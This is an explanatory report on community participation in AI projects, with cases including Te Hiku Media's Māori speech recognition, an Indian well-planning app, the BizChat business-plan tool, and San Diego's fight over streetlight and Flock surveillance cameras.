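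Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) recounts how the station came to use AI. In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that set it on a path of "digital innovation". They confirmed that the station's purpose was to pass on the Māori of their region from one generation to the next. The station opened an online archive in 2014, partly because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region. In 2017, after digitising thousands of hours of audio, staff began transcribing interviews with elders and marking local expressions. The work was slow, and they needed a faster method to transcribe the whole archive. Te Hiku Media then obtained a grant to teach computers Māori.

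Speech recognition suited this problem well, since a program that transcribed every recording perfectly would remove the obstacle the staff had met. This account is Te Hiku Media's own. Dragonfly Data Science's *Partnership for Papa Reo* (2019) also dates the move towards technology to the elders' encouragement in 2013, but Dragonfly is a partner in the work and so is not an independent source.

Public funds paid for much of Te Hiku Media's work on language technology. Waatea News (2019) lists a 2015 placement for an engineer and a later grant from a fund for Māori digital technology. In 2019, the government awarded Te Hiku Media and Dragonfly NZ$13 million over seven years for Papa Reo, a platform of language tools (RNZ, *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori*, 2019). Some of this money was tied to technology, like the AI grants that pushed other organisations towards projects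 they had not wanted. But Te Hiku Media had decided on its purpose years before it applied.

Te Hiku Media also kept control of the recordings. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) explains that Māori data sovereignty means holding anyone who uses Māori data to Māori laws and standards. Te Hiku Media considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. The drawback is that outside researchers cannot freely reuse the data. Te Hiku Media argues that releasing it would mainly help others, because most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open data.

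Control of the data would mean less if engineers alone decided when a model was good enough. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), all from Te Hiku Media, describe in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* how the organisation's language specialists can hold back a model. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of mistakes divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Te Hiku Media's rate fell from 27% to 10% over several versions, as engineers changed the type of model and increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000.

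One new version scored better and mostly fixed a fault that made the program lose text when the speaker changed. But the specialists noticed that it now misspelled words spoken in the regional accent. Speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h" but still write "wh", and the program had begun to turn *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The team refused to release it because it no longer recognised the accent of the people it was built for. They suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the problem, and solved it by adding about 90 hours of varied Māori speech and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that mixed the two languages. The rejected version also confused two tense markers, but the team would have accepted that fault for the time being because either word was grammatical.

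These results are good evidence that speakers can set the standard for a model and still improve its accuracy. An error rate does not measure whether the tools have led more people to speak Māori.

Masakhane, an online community that works on African-language translation, began with a technical gap. Translation programs worked well for a few languages with plenty of online text, but poorly or not at all for most African languages. African researchers started organising in 2019, largely as volunteers, and opened the work to speakers with no training in computing. Some people translated texts or judged a program's output, while others wrote code. In a 2020 paper, members reported benchmarks (standard tests of translation quality) for over 30 languages and human evaluations of the output for about a third of them.

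Masakhane's members took part in the research, which is more than most data projects offer. But they joined a project whose purpose was translation, so a speaker who thought her language needed schoolbooks more than software would have had little reason to join.

### Planning wells in rural India

A national employment scheme has been the main source of public money for wells, ponds and dams in rural India, but the money does not reach all villages and castes equally. *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools* (Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino, 2026) studies Commons Connect, an app that helps villagers plan such works and apply for them. A non-profit based at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi makes the app, and local civil society organisations run the pilots.

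One of these organisations' employees recalled that the first question was "not about which app to make" but why funds were so uneven from village to village. The process that resulted has four steps:

1. Software analyses satellite and environmental data to map ponds, crops and changes in the landscape.
2. "Landscape stewards", usually young people from the area, ask residents what satellites cannot detect, such as who owns a well, which castes benefit from it and whether it needs repair.
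3. Residents discuss the results and agree on proposals.
4. The app turns the proposals into a report, which goes to the village council and then to the local government for a group of villages.

The stewards' visits seem to have mattered most. Powerful families used to dominate village meetings, which were held in one place, and some lower-caste households that lived 2.5 kilometres away did not come. Stewards now go from settlement to settlement. One described finding two wells for the lowest castes and tribal groups and ten for other disadvantaged castes, then asking residents how to make the numbers equal. Stewards also learned planning work that only experts had done before. If the app contradicts the villagers, stewards take the villagers' word.

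The app also has serious shortcomings. In November 2025, the final report was available only in English. Stewards found the graphs hard to read and relied on staff to interpret them, and other residents could not realistically use the app at all. Ganapathy and colleagues warn that villagers could end up mainly supplying data. Of the 58 people they spoke to, 25 were residents who were neither stewards nor staff, and the partner organisations arranged the visits. The researchers say they cannot conclude that the app made anything fairer, because greater fairness would require resources to actually move towards poorer groups.

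They also think that AI probably played a modest part compared with the new meetings and training. Stewards with a paper map might have achieved many of the same results, though nobody has compared the two. The project's start may have been less open than the employee remembered, since a non-profit devoted to "participatory technologies" was likely to make some kind of app. As far as the study records, staff rather than farmers defined the problem.

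Ganapathy and colleagues do not report who paid for the app. The wells had a public budget, so villagers could apply to an existing fund for what they needed. This gives Commons Connect an advantage over most projects in this field. A landlord's app, for example, can show that a flat needs a plasterer, but there may be no fund to pay for one.

### A business plan in an hour

BizChat, an AI tool that drafts business plans, is a mixed case. Romero Lauro and colleagues introduced it at Prototype PGH, a feminist makerspace (a shared workshop with tools such as laser cutters) in Pittsburgh that supports small businesses. One of the three researchers had been a member of the makerspace for eight years. Another, Gautam, is the critic who argued that co-designing AI makes the technology seem inevitable.

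The BizChat project grew out of earlier workshops on generative AI at another small-business centre, so generative AI was part of it from the start. Business owners at those workshops had no time for general lessons on AI, and its value to them was often unclear. The researchers therefore chose a task with an obvious use: writing the formal business plans that grants and loans often require. They designed the tool, and the makerspace checked sample plans and later the findings. Owners could use BizChat without sharing their data, and 18 of the 48 users did so. The tool was free, but the researchers could not afford to run their own model and relied on OpenAI's, which worried owners who wanted to protect their ideas.

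Two owners said a business plan that had once taken them six months now took an hour or less. One of them, who designs jewellery and clothing, used her plan to get into a major international fashion event, after a friend helped with the financial projections. Other owners met to improve their plans together. These relationships are the community assets the researchers had hoped to build on, and BizChat gave people a reason to use them.

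However, the 20 users with suitable records averaged fewer than one text edit each after the draft appeared. A business adviser feared that a polished plan could win money for someone who lacked the skills to run a business. Only four people completed the second survey, so there is little evidence on whether users became more confident or capable. Funders could also help by asking for less paperwork, but neither the researchers nor the makerspace could decide that.

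The researchers advertised the workshops as business planning sessions and played down the AI to avoid putting off anxious owners. One interviewee, who avoids AI for political, environmental and creative reasons, objected that this made AI seem normal and took away people's chance to refuse it. The researchers accepted the criticism and recommend that later projects make AI's role clear from the start.

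### What researchers have measured

Community-based participatory research has the strongest outcome evidence of the five methods, because public health researchers have tested some of its programmes in controlled trials. Those trials concern health, so they support working in partnership but provide little evidence about AI. For the other methods, the evidence on AI is mostly case reports, often written by people who ran the project.

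Design justice has inspired a lot of research, but few studies have tested it. In 10 of the 26 papers that Lupetti and colleagues reviewed, researchers and participants mainly exchanged information, while 5 advocated or attempted an equal partnership. Most of the 26 produced ideas, theories or methods rather than working systems. DAIR's rule about need-finding is a recommendation supported mainly by the record of projects that did not follow it.

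*Empowering Local Communities Using Artificial Intelligence* explains why better evidence is hard to get. Residents join such projects voluntarily, so researchers cannot ethically assign them to different levels of involvement. People who helped build a system may also overestimate its effects.

Researchers could make some useful comparisons without experimenting on residents. If villages join Commons Connect at different times, researchers could compare the works officials approve in early-joining and late-joining villages, and record which castes benefit from each new well. Villages that join early may be better organised, so researchers would also need figures from before the app arrived.

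### Time, money and researchers who leave

These methods take a long time, and few funders pay for the slow parts. Academic grants, for example, seldom cover an engineer to maintain a system for years. Lupetti and colleagues add that community work is hard to continue after the funding ends and can exhaust the researchers who do it. They recommend long-term alliances with community organisations and activists, so that the work does not depend on one academic's career.

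Te Hiku Media has gone further by employing the specialists itself. Nine of the 11 people on its data science project are Indigenous, and the organisation will still exist if a university partner leaves. But it built this team over years with public money, which a tenants' association could not do. The seven-year grant for Papa Reo began in 2020, so Te Hiku Media too will soon need new funds.

But it could build less. DAIR favours small systems for specific tasks over an "everything machine", and a spreadsheet of repair requests is easier to maintain than either kind of system. The first stage of need-finding can also be quick. A week spent reading the landlord's repair records and visiting a few tenants may be enough to find out that the crew is too small.

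Romero Lauro and colleagues suggest that communities could control how a tool is introduced without running the servers. Two BizChat users wanted to hold their own workshops, one in her garage with food for 10 to 15 people. This would let the work spread without the researchers, but only while somebody else kept the software running and paid for the model. Before the first workshop, researchers should agree on who will take over the costs and what people can keep if nobody does.

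### Who speaks for a community

All of these methods rely on someone to say what the community needs. In the Indian villages, that person was often a steward. Stewards come from the community, but Ganapathy and colleagues describe them as a small, relatively privileged group with more education and better contacts than most residents. Stewards may describe a poor household's needs accurately, but the household has no easy way to correct them if they don't.

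Trust is one basis for speaking on others' behalf. A BizChat user who mentors young people wanted to introduce the tool in his part of Pittsburgh himself because "If I did it, they'd believe it." He was probably right, and outsiders would have struggled to earn the same trust. But people's trust in him does not authorise him to make decisions for them.

Organisations can offer a clearer mandate. Te Hiku Media belongs to five tribes, whose trustees represent them, so its members know whom to hold responsible. Lupetti and colleagues found that participants in AI projects seldom come from community-led organisations. But such organisations also have insiders. Long-standing tenants with free evenings may run a tenants' association, while a family that arrived last month, or one that fears eviction, never attends.

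No choice of representative removes this problem, but it matters less if different people answer different questions. Anyone who lives with damp can describe it. Two or three language specialists can judge whether a program spells a word correctly. A decision that binds everyone, such as spending the repair budget on software, needs representatives whom the rest of the community can question and replace. Organisers can also meet separately with people who stay silent in public, as the stewards did by visiting settlements, and can publish a list of the groups they failed to reach.

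### Needs that conflict and needs beyond design

Even a perfectly representative group may disagree. Suppose a village has money for one well. Forty lower-caste households share two wells, or 20 households per well, while 100 other households share ten, or 10 per well. If everyone votes for a well nearby, the larger group gets it. If the aim is equal access, the well goes to the smaller group, which would still have about 13 households per well.

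Residents can use a map to establish how many wells there are, but they have to decide for themselves which rule is fair. Commons Connect's organisers openly took a side by setting out to make the distribution more equal. Designers who claim only to be facilitating may end up supporting whichever group is larger or louder. It would be better for residents to agree on the rule before they know where the well would go, although in a small village most people can guess the location.

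Some needs are beyond any design project, because designers cannot raise a tenant's wages, change eviction law or fill an empty post in the repair crew. A careful process that ends with such a finding can still be worth residents' time if it produces evidence they can use elsewhere, as the air pollution project did with its smoke recordings. If it doesn't, critics could fairly say that it wasted their time. To support residents in using such evidence, designers would have to put the residents' campaign ahead of their own prototype. They might help tenants turn a year of waiting times into a one-page case for a second repair crew, and look after the children while the tenants present it to the council.

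## Giving affected people a say in whether to build

Tenants can use a year of repair waiting times to show the council that its repair crew is too small, but the council can still buy a chatbot. A better workshop would not change this, because the council makes the decision. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want to change who decides, and to make not building the system an option. Many of their ideas come from science and technology studies (STS), where researchers debated public control of new technologies long before AI co-design began.

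### Deciding early with little knowledge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but at that stage they know too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are obvious, businesses and people's habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

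Inviting tenants at the start therefore doesn't guarantee a good decision, since they have to guess too. Collingridge recommended choices whose mistakes people can spot quickly and reverse easily. A housing office could follow this advice by trying a chatbot for three months, keeping the telephone line open, and agreeing with tenants beforehand on which results would end the trial.

*See-through Science* (2004), a pamphlet by James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis for the think tank Demos, called for public engagement to move "upstream", to the stage when scientists and funders are still choosing what to develop. Much of Britain's public debate about genetically modified crops had come after companies developed them, and Wilsdon and Willis hoped the debate about nanotechnology would start earlier. They wanted people to discuss why anyone needed a technology and who would control it, as well as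 its risks.

Critics pointed out that early engagement can still take the technology as given. For example, a public meeting about nanotechnology starts from nanotechnology, however early it takes place. The same is true of the six fusion power projects that Verma, Snyder and colleagues (2026) describe in *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development*. The projects, which include design workshops and a virtual-reality model of a fusion plant, are early, since nobody expects fusion to be widely used before mid-century. The researchers reject the idea that people oppose energy projects out of ignorance, and want communities to influence decisions about waste, safety and land. But because all six projects start from fusion, they are better suited to asking how to build a plant than whether to spend the money on another source of energy.

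Andy Stirling, a researcher at the University of Sussex, argued in 2008 that the important difference is between "opening up" and "closing down" a choice. An assessment closes down a choice if it ends in a single recommendation, and opens it up if it shows which options look best under which assumptions. Experts and citizens can do either. A tenants' panel that asks for a chatbot with larger buttons has closed the choice down. It would open the choice up by reporting that hiring another plumber would cut waiting times most, but that removing duplicate requests would help most if the office cannot hire. Officials could still pick the assumption they prefer, but they would have to defend it.

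*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, combines several of these ideas in four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking through possible effects, and reflexivity means that researchers examine their own assumptions and interests. Inclusion means involving other people, and responsiveness means changing course because of what they say. A project that lacks only responsiveness could hold good discussions and still build what it had already planned.

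The framework grew partly out of SPICE, a British project that did change course. SPICE studied whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth, and its researchers planned to test the equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high. The research council funding the project first had an independent panel review the test. The panel asked for more work, including more discussion with the public and critics, and the council postponed the test. In 2012 the project's leader cancelled the test, citing a dispute over a patent application and the lack of rules for such research. The review probably gave these problems time to emerge, but it was not the only cause of the cancellation, and local residents never had the power to stop the test.

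Institutions invite people to take part in all these exercises. In 2007 the STS scholar Brian Wynne contrasted this with "uninvited" participation, in which people organise around an issue without waiting to be asked. Uninvited participants choose the question themselves instead of answering one set by an institution, as invited participants usually do.

### Who decides, and what happens after a "no"

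The table compares five ways of giving people a say in whether to build.

| Mechanism | Who holds the power | When it applies | What happens after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deliberation in a public agency | The agency's leaders | When somebody proposes a system | Leaders can drop the proposal, change it or go ahead |
| Community panel for research proposals | The funder, which may share the choice with the panel | Before the funder awards money | Another proposal gets the money |
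| Grant for a needs phase | The community group, within the funder's terms | Before anyone proposes a system | The group uses the rest of the money for something else, if the terms allow |
| Community or cooperative ownership | The members | Throughout the system's life | Members don't build the system, or switch it off |
| Organised refusal | Officials or managers, under pressure from residents | At any time | Those in charge give way or wait |

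The best-developed method for public agencies is the Situate AI Guidebook, which Kawakami, Coston and colleagues published in 2024. They designed it with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four American public agencies and three advocacy groups. An agency uses its questions to discuss whether, and under what conditions, to go ahead with a proposed AI system. The questions cover the system's goals and intended use, social and legal considerations, the limits of the data and model, and how the agency would govern the system. But the agency still makes the decision. The 2024 paper describes the design process, so it isn't evidence that using the guidebook stops bad projects.

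An agency could at least tell participants how much power they have. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, recommends written terms of reference that set out the scope, authority and limits of a deliberation. It also recommends a log of the arguments and judgements on each side. If leaders could ignore the result, tenants could learn this from the terms before deciding whether to attend.

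Community panels review research proposals before researchers have money to build anything. Not-Equal, a British network that funded research on digital technology and social justice, invited citizens to join such a panel. According to Not-Equal's *Opening research commissioning to civic participation*, panel members in the first funding round set their own criteria, based on their experience of injustice, and helped choose the projects. Johnson and Crivellaro's *Creating a community panel to review HCI research proposals* describes this as a way for distinct groups of citizens to develop and apply a test of social impact.

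Such a panel's influence depends on how much its scores count. Suppose that experts give one proposal 90 points and another 70, while the panel gives them 40 and 80. If the panel's scores count for a fifth of the total, the experts' favourite wins by 80 to 72. The panel's favourite wins only if the panel's scores count for more than a third. Even a panel with full control can only choose among the proposals it receives, and a fund for digital research will not receive a proposal to hire a caretaker.

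Health research has a longer history of sharing such decisions. In *Is Co-production Just a Pipe Dream for Applied Health Research Commissioning?*, Tembo, Morrow and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature and found that involving patients early in funding decisions can improve the quality and impact of research, but that professionals' power over the process limits what patients can do.

Funders could also change what applicants may ask for. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (2024) recommends that community members help write calls for proposals, sit on review panels and lead or co-lead projects. It also recommends that funders pay for research on the effects of technologies as well as research that improves them. A funder could go further and pay for a study of community needs with no commitment to build a system afterward.

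The terms of the second phase would determine whether the first was really open. If a tenants' association gets £15,000 to study repairs and can then claim £85,000 only for software, it loses the £85,000 by concluding that it needs no software, so members have a strong reason to find a use for an app. They would not have that reason if they could spend the money on whatever the study supported, including a plumber.

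Ownership gives people control both before and after a system is built. Srivastava argues in *Building Community Governance for AI* that cooperatives and collectives can share power and resources, and can design alternatives to large companies' products. Te Hiku Media's language specialists already exercise similar control when they hold back a speech model. But owners control only their own system. A tenants' cooperative could decide not to build a program that ranks repair requests, but its landlord could still buy one.

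Refusal means that affected people decide against a system and organisers treat this as a legitimate result. Lupetti and colleagues note that participatory design has questioned technological progress enough to make room for refusal. People can also refuse one use of a system and accept another. For instance, residents might welcome streetlights that count cars but object to letting the police watch the footage.

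### Turning an invitation into a right

An organisation that offers any of these mechanisms voluntarily can withdraw it if it dislikes the answer. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore want participation to have "teeth", meaning legal and institutional backing. They suggest new regulatory procedures, outside audits and other models of ownership. They focus on the terms of participation because a developer who sets those terms alone still has arbitrary power over participants, however well it treats them.

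Mushkani and colleagues propose the broadest version of this idea, a "Right to AI". They base it on the "right to the city", the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's term for residents' collective right to shape the place they live in. Their scheme has two levels above company-led participation. At the lower level, governments set rules and hold consultations. At the higher level, citizens control AI through bodies such as data trusts, cooperatives that own training data, and assemblies that oversee how organisations use a system. Local AI councils would start as advisers and might later gain the power to make decisions.

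Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that citizens may lack expertise, local bodies may make conflicting rules, and a community may be prejudiced. They reply that specialists would still guide technical choices, central regulation would set broad standards, and mediators could help settle disputes. These safeguards are reasonable, but they move some of the citizens' power back to experts and the state.

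The proposal is less developed on refusal. Mushkani and colleagues discuss nine examples of participatory AI, and the main outcomes they list include datasets, prototypes and evidence of disagreement, but no decision against building a system. A right to influence AI might do little for people who want no AI in a particular service. *The urban right to AI* is more specific, and includes outright prohibitions, checkpoints from the framing of a project to its maintenance, and contract clauses requiring a city to recommission a system or let it expire. Residents of San Diego won a law with a similar yearly check, which shows how such a rule can work in practice.

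### Streetlights in San Diego

In 2016 San Diego's council approved a $30 million project with General Electric to fit streetlights with energy-saving bulbs and sensors. According to Marx, in *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”*, the sensors would publish data on weather, traffic and parking, and the city expected the energy savings to cover the cost. The sensors also had cameras. The police took well over a year to realise this and started using the footage in 2018, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a local group working with immigrants and refugees.

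The city's sustainability department had presented the lights as a green project, so residents had little reason to ask about policing in 2016. By the time they did, the city had about 3,000 camera-equipped lights. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and it is hard to change once they are clear.

Nobody had invited residents to redesign the system. Privacy, civil rights and immigrant groups joined technology experts in the TRUST SD Coalition, which had 30 member organisations. Cities Today reported that the coalition had pushed since 2019 for more oversight of surveillance technology. It also proposed its own ordinances. In September 2020 the mayor ordered the sensors and cameras turned off until an ordinance was in place. Tamrat writes that the council passed one unanimously in August 2022.

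The ordinance required public disclosure of surveillance technologies and a council vote on them. City departments had to prepare an impact report and a use policy, then report yearly. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *TRUST Ordinances Compliance Guide* (2026) explains how to write them. The ordinance gave residents a fixed occasion to object but did not give the coalition a veto.

The coalition soon lost several decisions. In 2023 the Privacy Advisory Board recommended that the council reject the police policy on automated licence plate readers, which use AI to make a searchable record of passing vehicles. DSA San Diego, a coalition member, says the board found that the policy did not comply with the ordinance. That August the council approved cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights anyway (Axios, *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*, 2023). It later cut many of the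 ordinance's transparency rules, according to EFF, a digital rights organisation. In December 2025 the council renewed the policies for 54 police technologies. The plate reader policy passed by 5 votes to 3 (Times of San Diego, *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition*, 2025).

Support for the cameras, plate readers supplied by the company Flock, collapsed in the autumn of 2026. Murray (2026) reported in *Councilman Whitburn calls for removal of Flock cameras after repeated support* that Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly supported the cameras, called for their removal in October because they were causing too much fear. Then news broke that the police had used them in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim. Two more council members changed sides, giving the majority enough votes to override a veto, although the mayor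 had already said he would not use one. These later details come from *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), an NBC report reposted by PANA.

On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to end the contract with Flock and 5–2 to withdraw its authorisation for the smart streetlights. Most officers lost access the next day, and on 20 November Flock confirmed it had disconnected its services. The city kept data already collected as evidence and planned to delete the rest. The firm that provided the cameras is to remove them, but a coalition member was still urging residents to make sure it did in an interview published on 1 December. He also told Varela (2026), in *Another Big Win Against Flock in San Diego*, that police cars still carry plate readers and that the department wants to send drones to emergency calls. More than 50 other surveillance technologies remain in use.

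### What changed the council's mind

Organising was necessary for this result, or at least very helpful. The coalition had campaigned for the law that put the cameras before the council every year, and had kept pressing the issue after losing in 2023 and 2025. But it had made much the same case in those years. In 2026 there was also a national campaign against Flock, widespread fear of immigration raids, and a police scandal days before the vote. According to the member Varela interviewed, the coalition would still have had a 5 to 4 majority without the scandal. A majority that small could not have overridden a veto.

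Many accounts of the case come from the coalition's members and supporters, who have reason to stress the campaign's role. But public records of the votes and dates show that officials ended a system after sustained local opposition. This is stronger evidence than there is for most of the other mechanisms. There is no comparable published case of an agency abandoning an AI system because of the Situate AI Guidebook or a community panel.

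However, San Diego residents did not stop either system before it was built. They objected to the first after the city had installed it, and failed to prevent the second. According to EFF, the newer cameras cost the city more than $3.5 million in one year. Getting a system removed after installation spares people future harm, but it doesn't recover the money spent or undo the years of surveillance.

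### Advice without authority

The Privacy Advisory Board is a useful test of procedures that only produce advice. Its members had a legal role and made a clear recommendation in 2023, but the council did the opposite. A guidebook has even less authority, since an agency can stop using it. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a critique of AI ethics toolkits, recommends that toolkits treat ethics as a matter for collective action and help staff press their leaders for time and resources. Such a toolkit would suit a repair worker who sees a flaw in a proposal but cannot reject it.

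Rejected advice can still matter later. DSA San Diego went back to the board's recommendation two years after the council rejected it. A written warning also makes it harder for officials to say that nobody foresaw a problem. Requiring an agency to publish its reasons whenever it overrules an advisory body could strengthen this effect with little extra work.

Reviewers need a manageable workload as well as authority. San Diego's ordinance covered about 300 technologies across the city's departments, including environmental monitors. None had completed the process when the council considered giving departments three more years. StateScoop reported that the board would have to review seven or eight technologies a month to meet the new deadline. It also reported that few people came to some of the public meetings and that several residents called the ordinance a waste of resources. When the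 council voted on 54 police technologies in December 2025, it heard nearly six hours of testimony and debate, or less than seven minutes per technology. A city would do better to reserve full hearings for systems that can seriously harm people who cannot avoid them, and to use a short form for the rest.

### Who should be able to block a system

A binding veto would solve the problem of ignored advice but create others. If five groups each hold a veto, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, only 59% of good projects would go ahead (0.9⁵). The groups that use their vetoes may also be unrepresentative. Forty tenants with free evenings could block a translation service that 200 others need, and those 200 might be the tenants least able to attend a meeting in English.

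San Diego's cameras also did some good. Footage from the first system helped police investigate a fatal shooting at a restaurant and helped prosecutors convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. During several hours of testimony at the November meeting, speakers overwhelmingly opposed the Flock contract, but they were not a random sample of the city. At least the final decision belonged to an elected council, and residents who wanted the cameras can vote its members out.

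Majority rule has the opposite weakness, because it can give almost no protection to a minority that a tool would harm. If a landlord plans to use software to predict which tenants will fall behind on rent, most tenants may support it because it will never flag them, but the few it does flag could lose their homes.

The case for a veto is strongest when a system is compulsory and its harms fall on an identifiable group. People who want translated messages can use them while others ignore them, so nobody needs the power to block that service for everyone. But tenants cannot opt out of a rent prediction, so their representatives could have the power to suspend it for, say, six months while the landlord had to answer their objections before an independent panel. A suspension would give a minority influence without letting it decide the matter permanently.

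No procedure guarantees that a refusal will last. San Diego switched off its first cameras in 2020 and approved new ones three years later. San Francisco adopted strict controls on police surveillance in 2019, but its voters loosened them in 2024. *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) examines this reversal. People are entitled to change their minds, and a technology may improve. But the yearly vote that let San Diego's residents end a system also means they have to keep taking part, while the police department and its suppliers can pay staff to do so.
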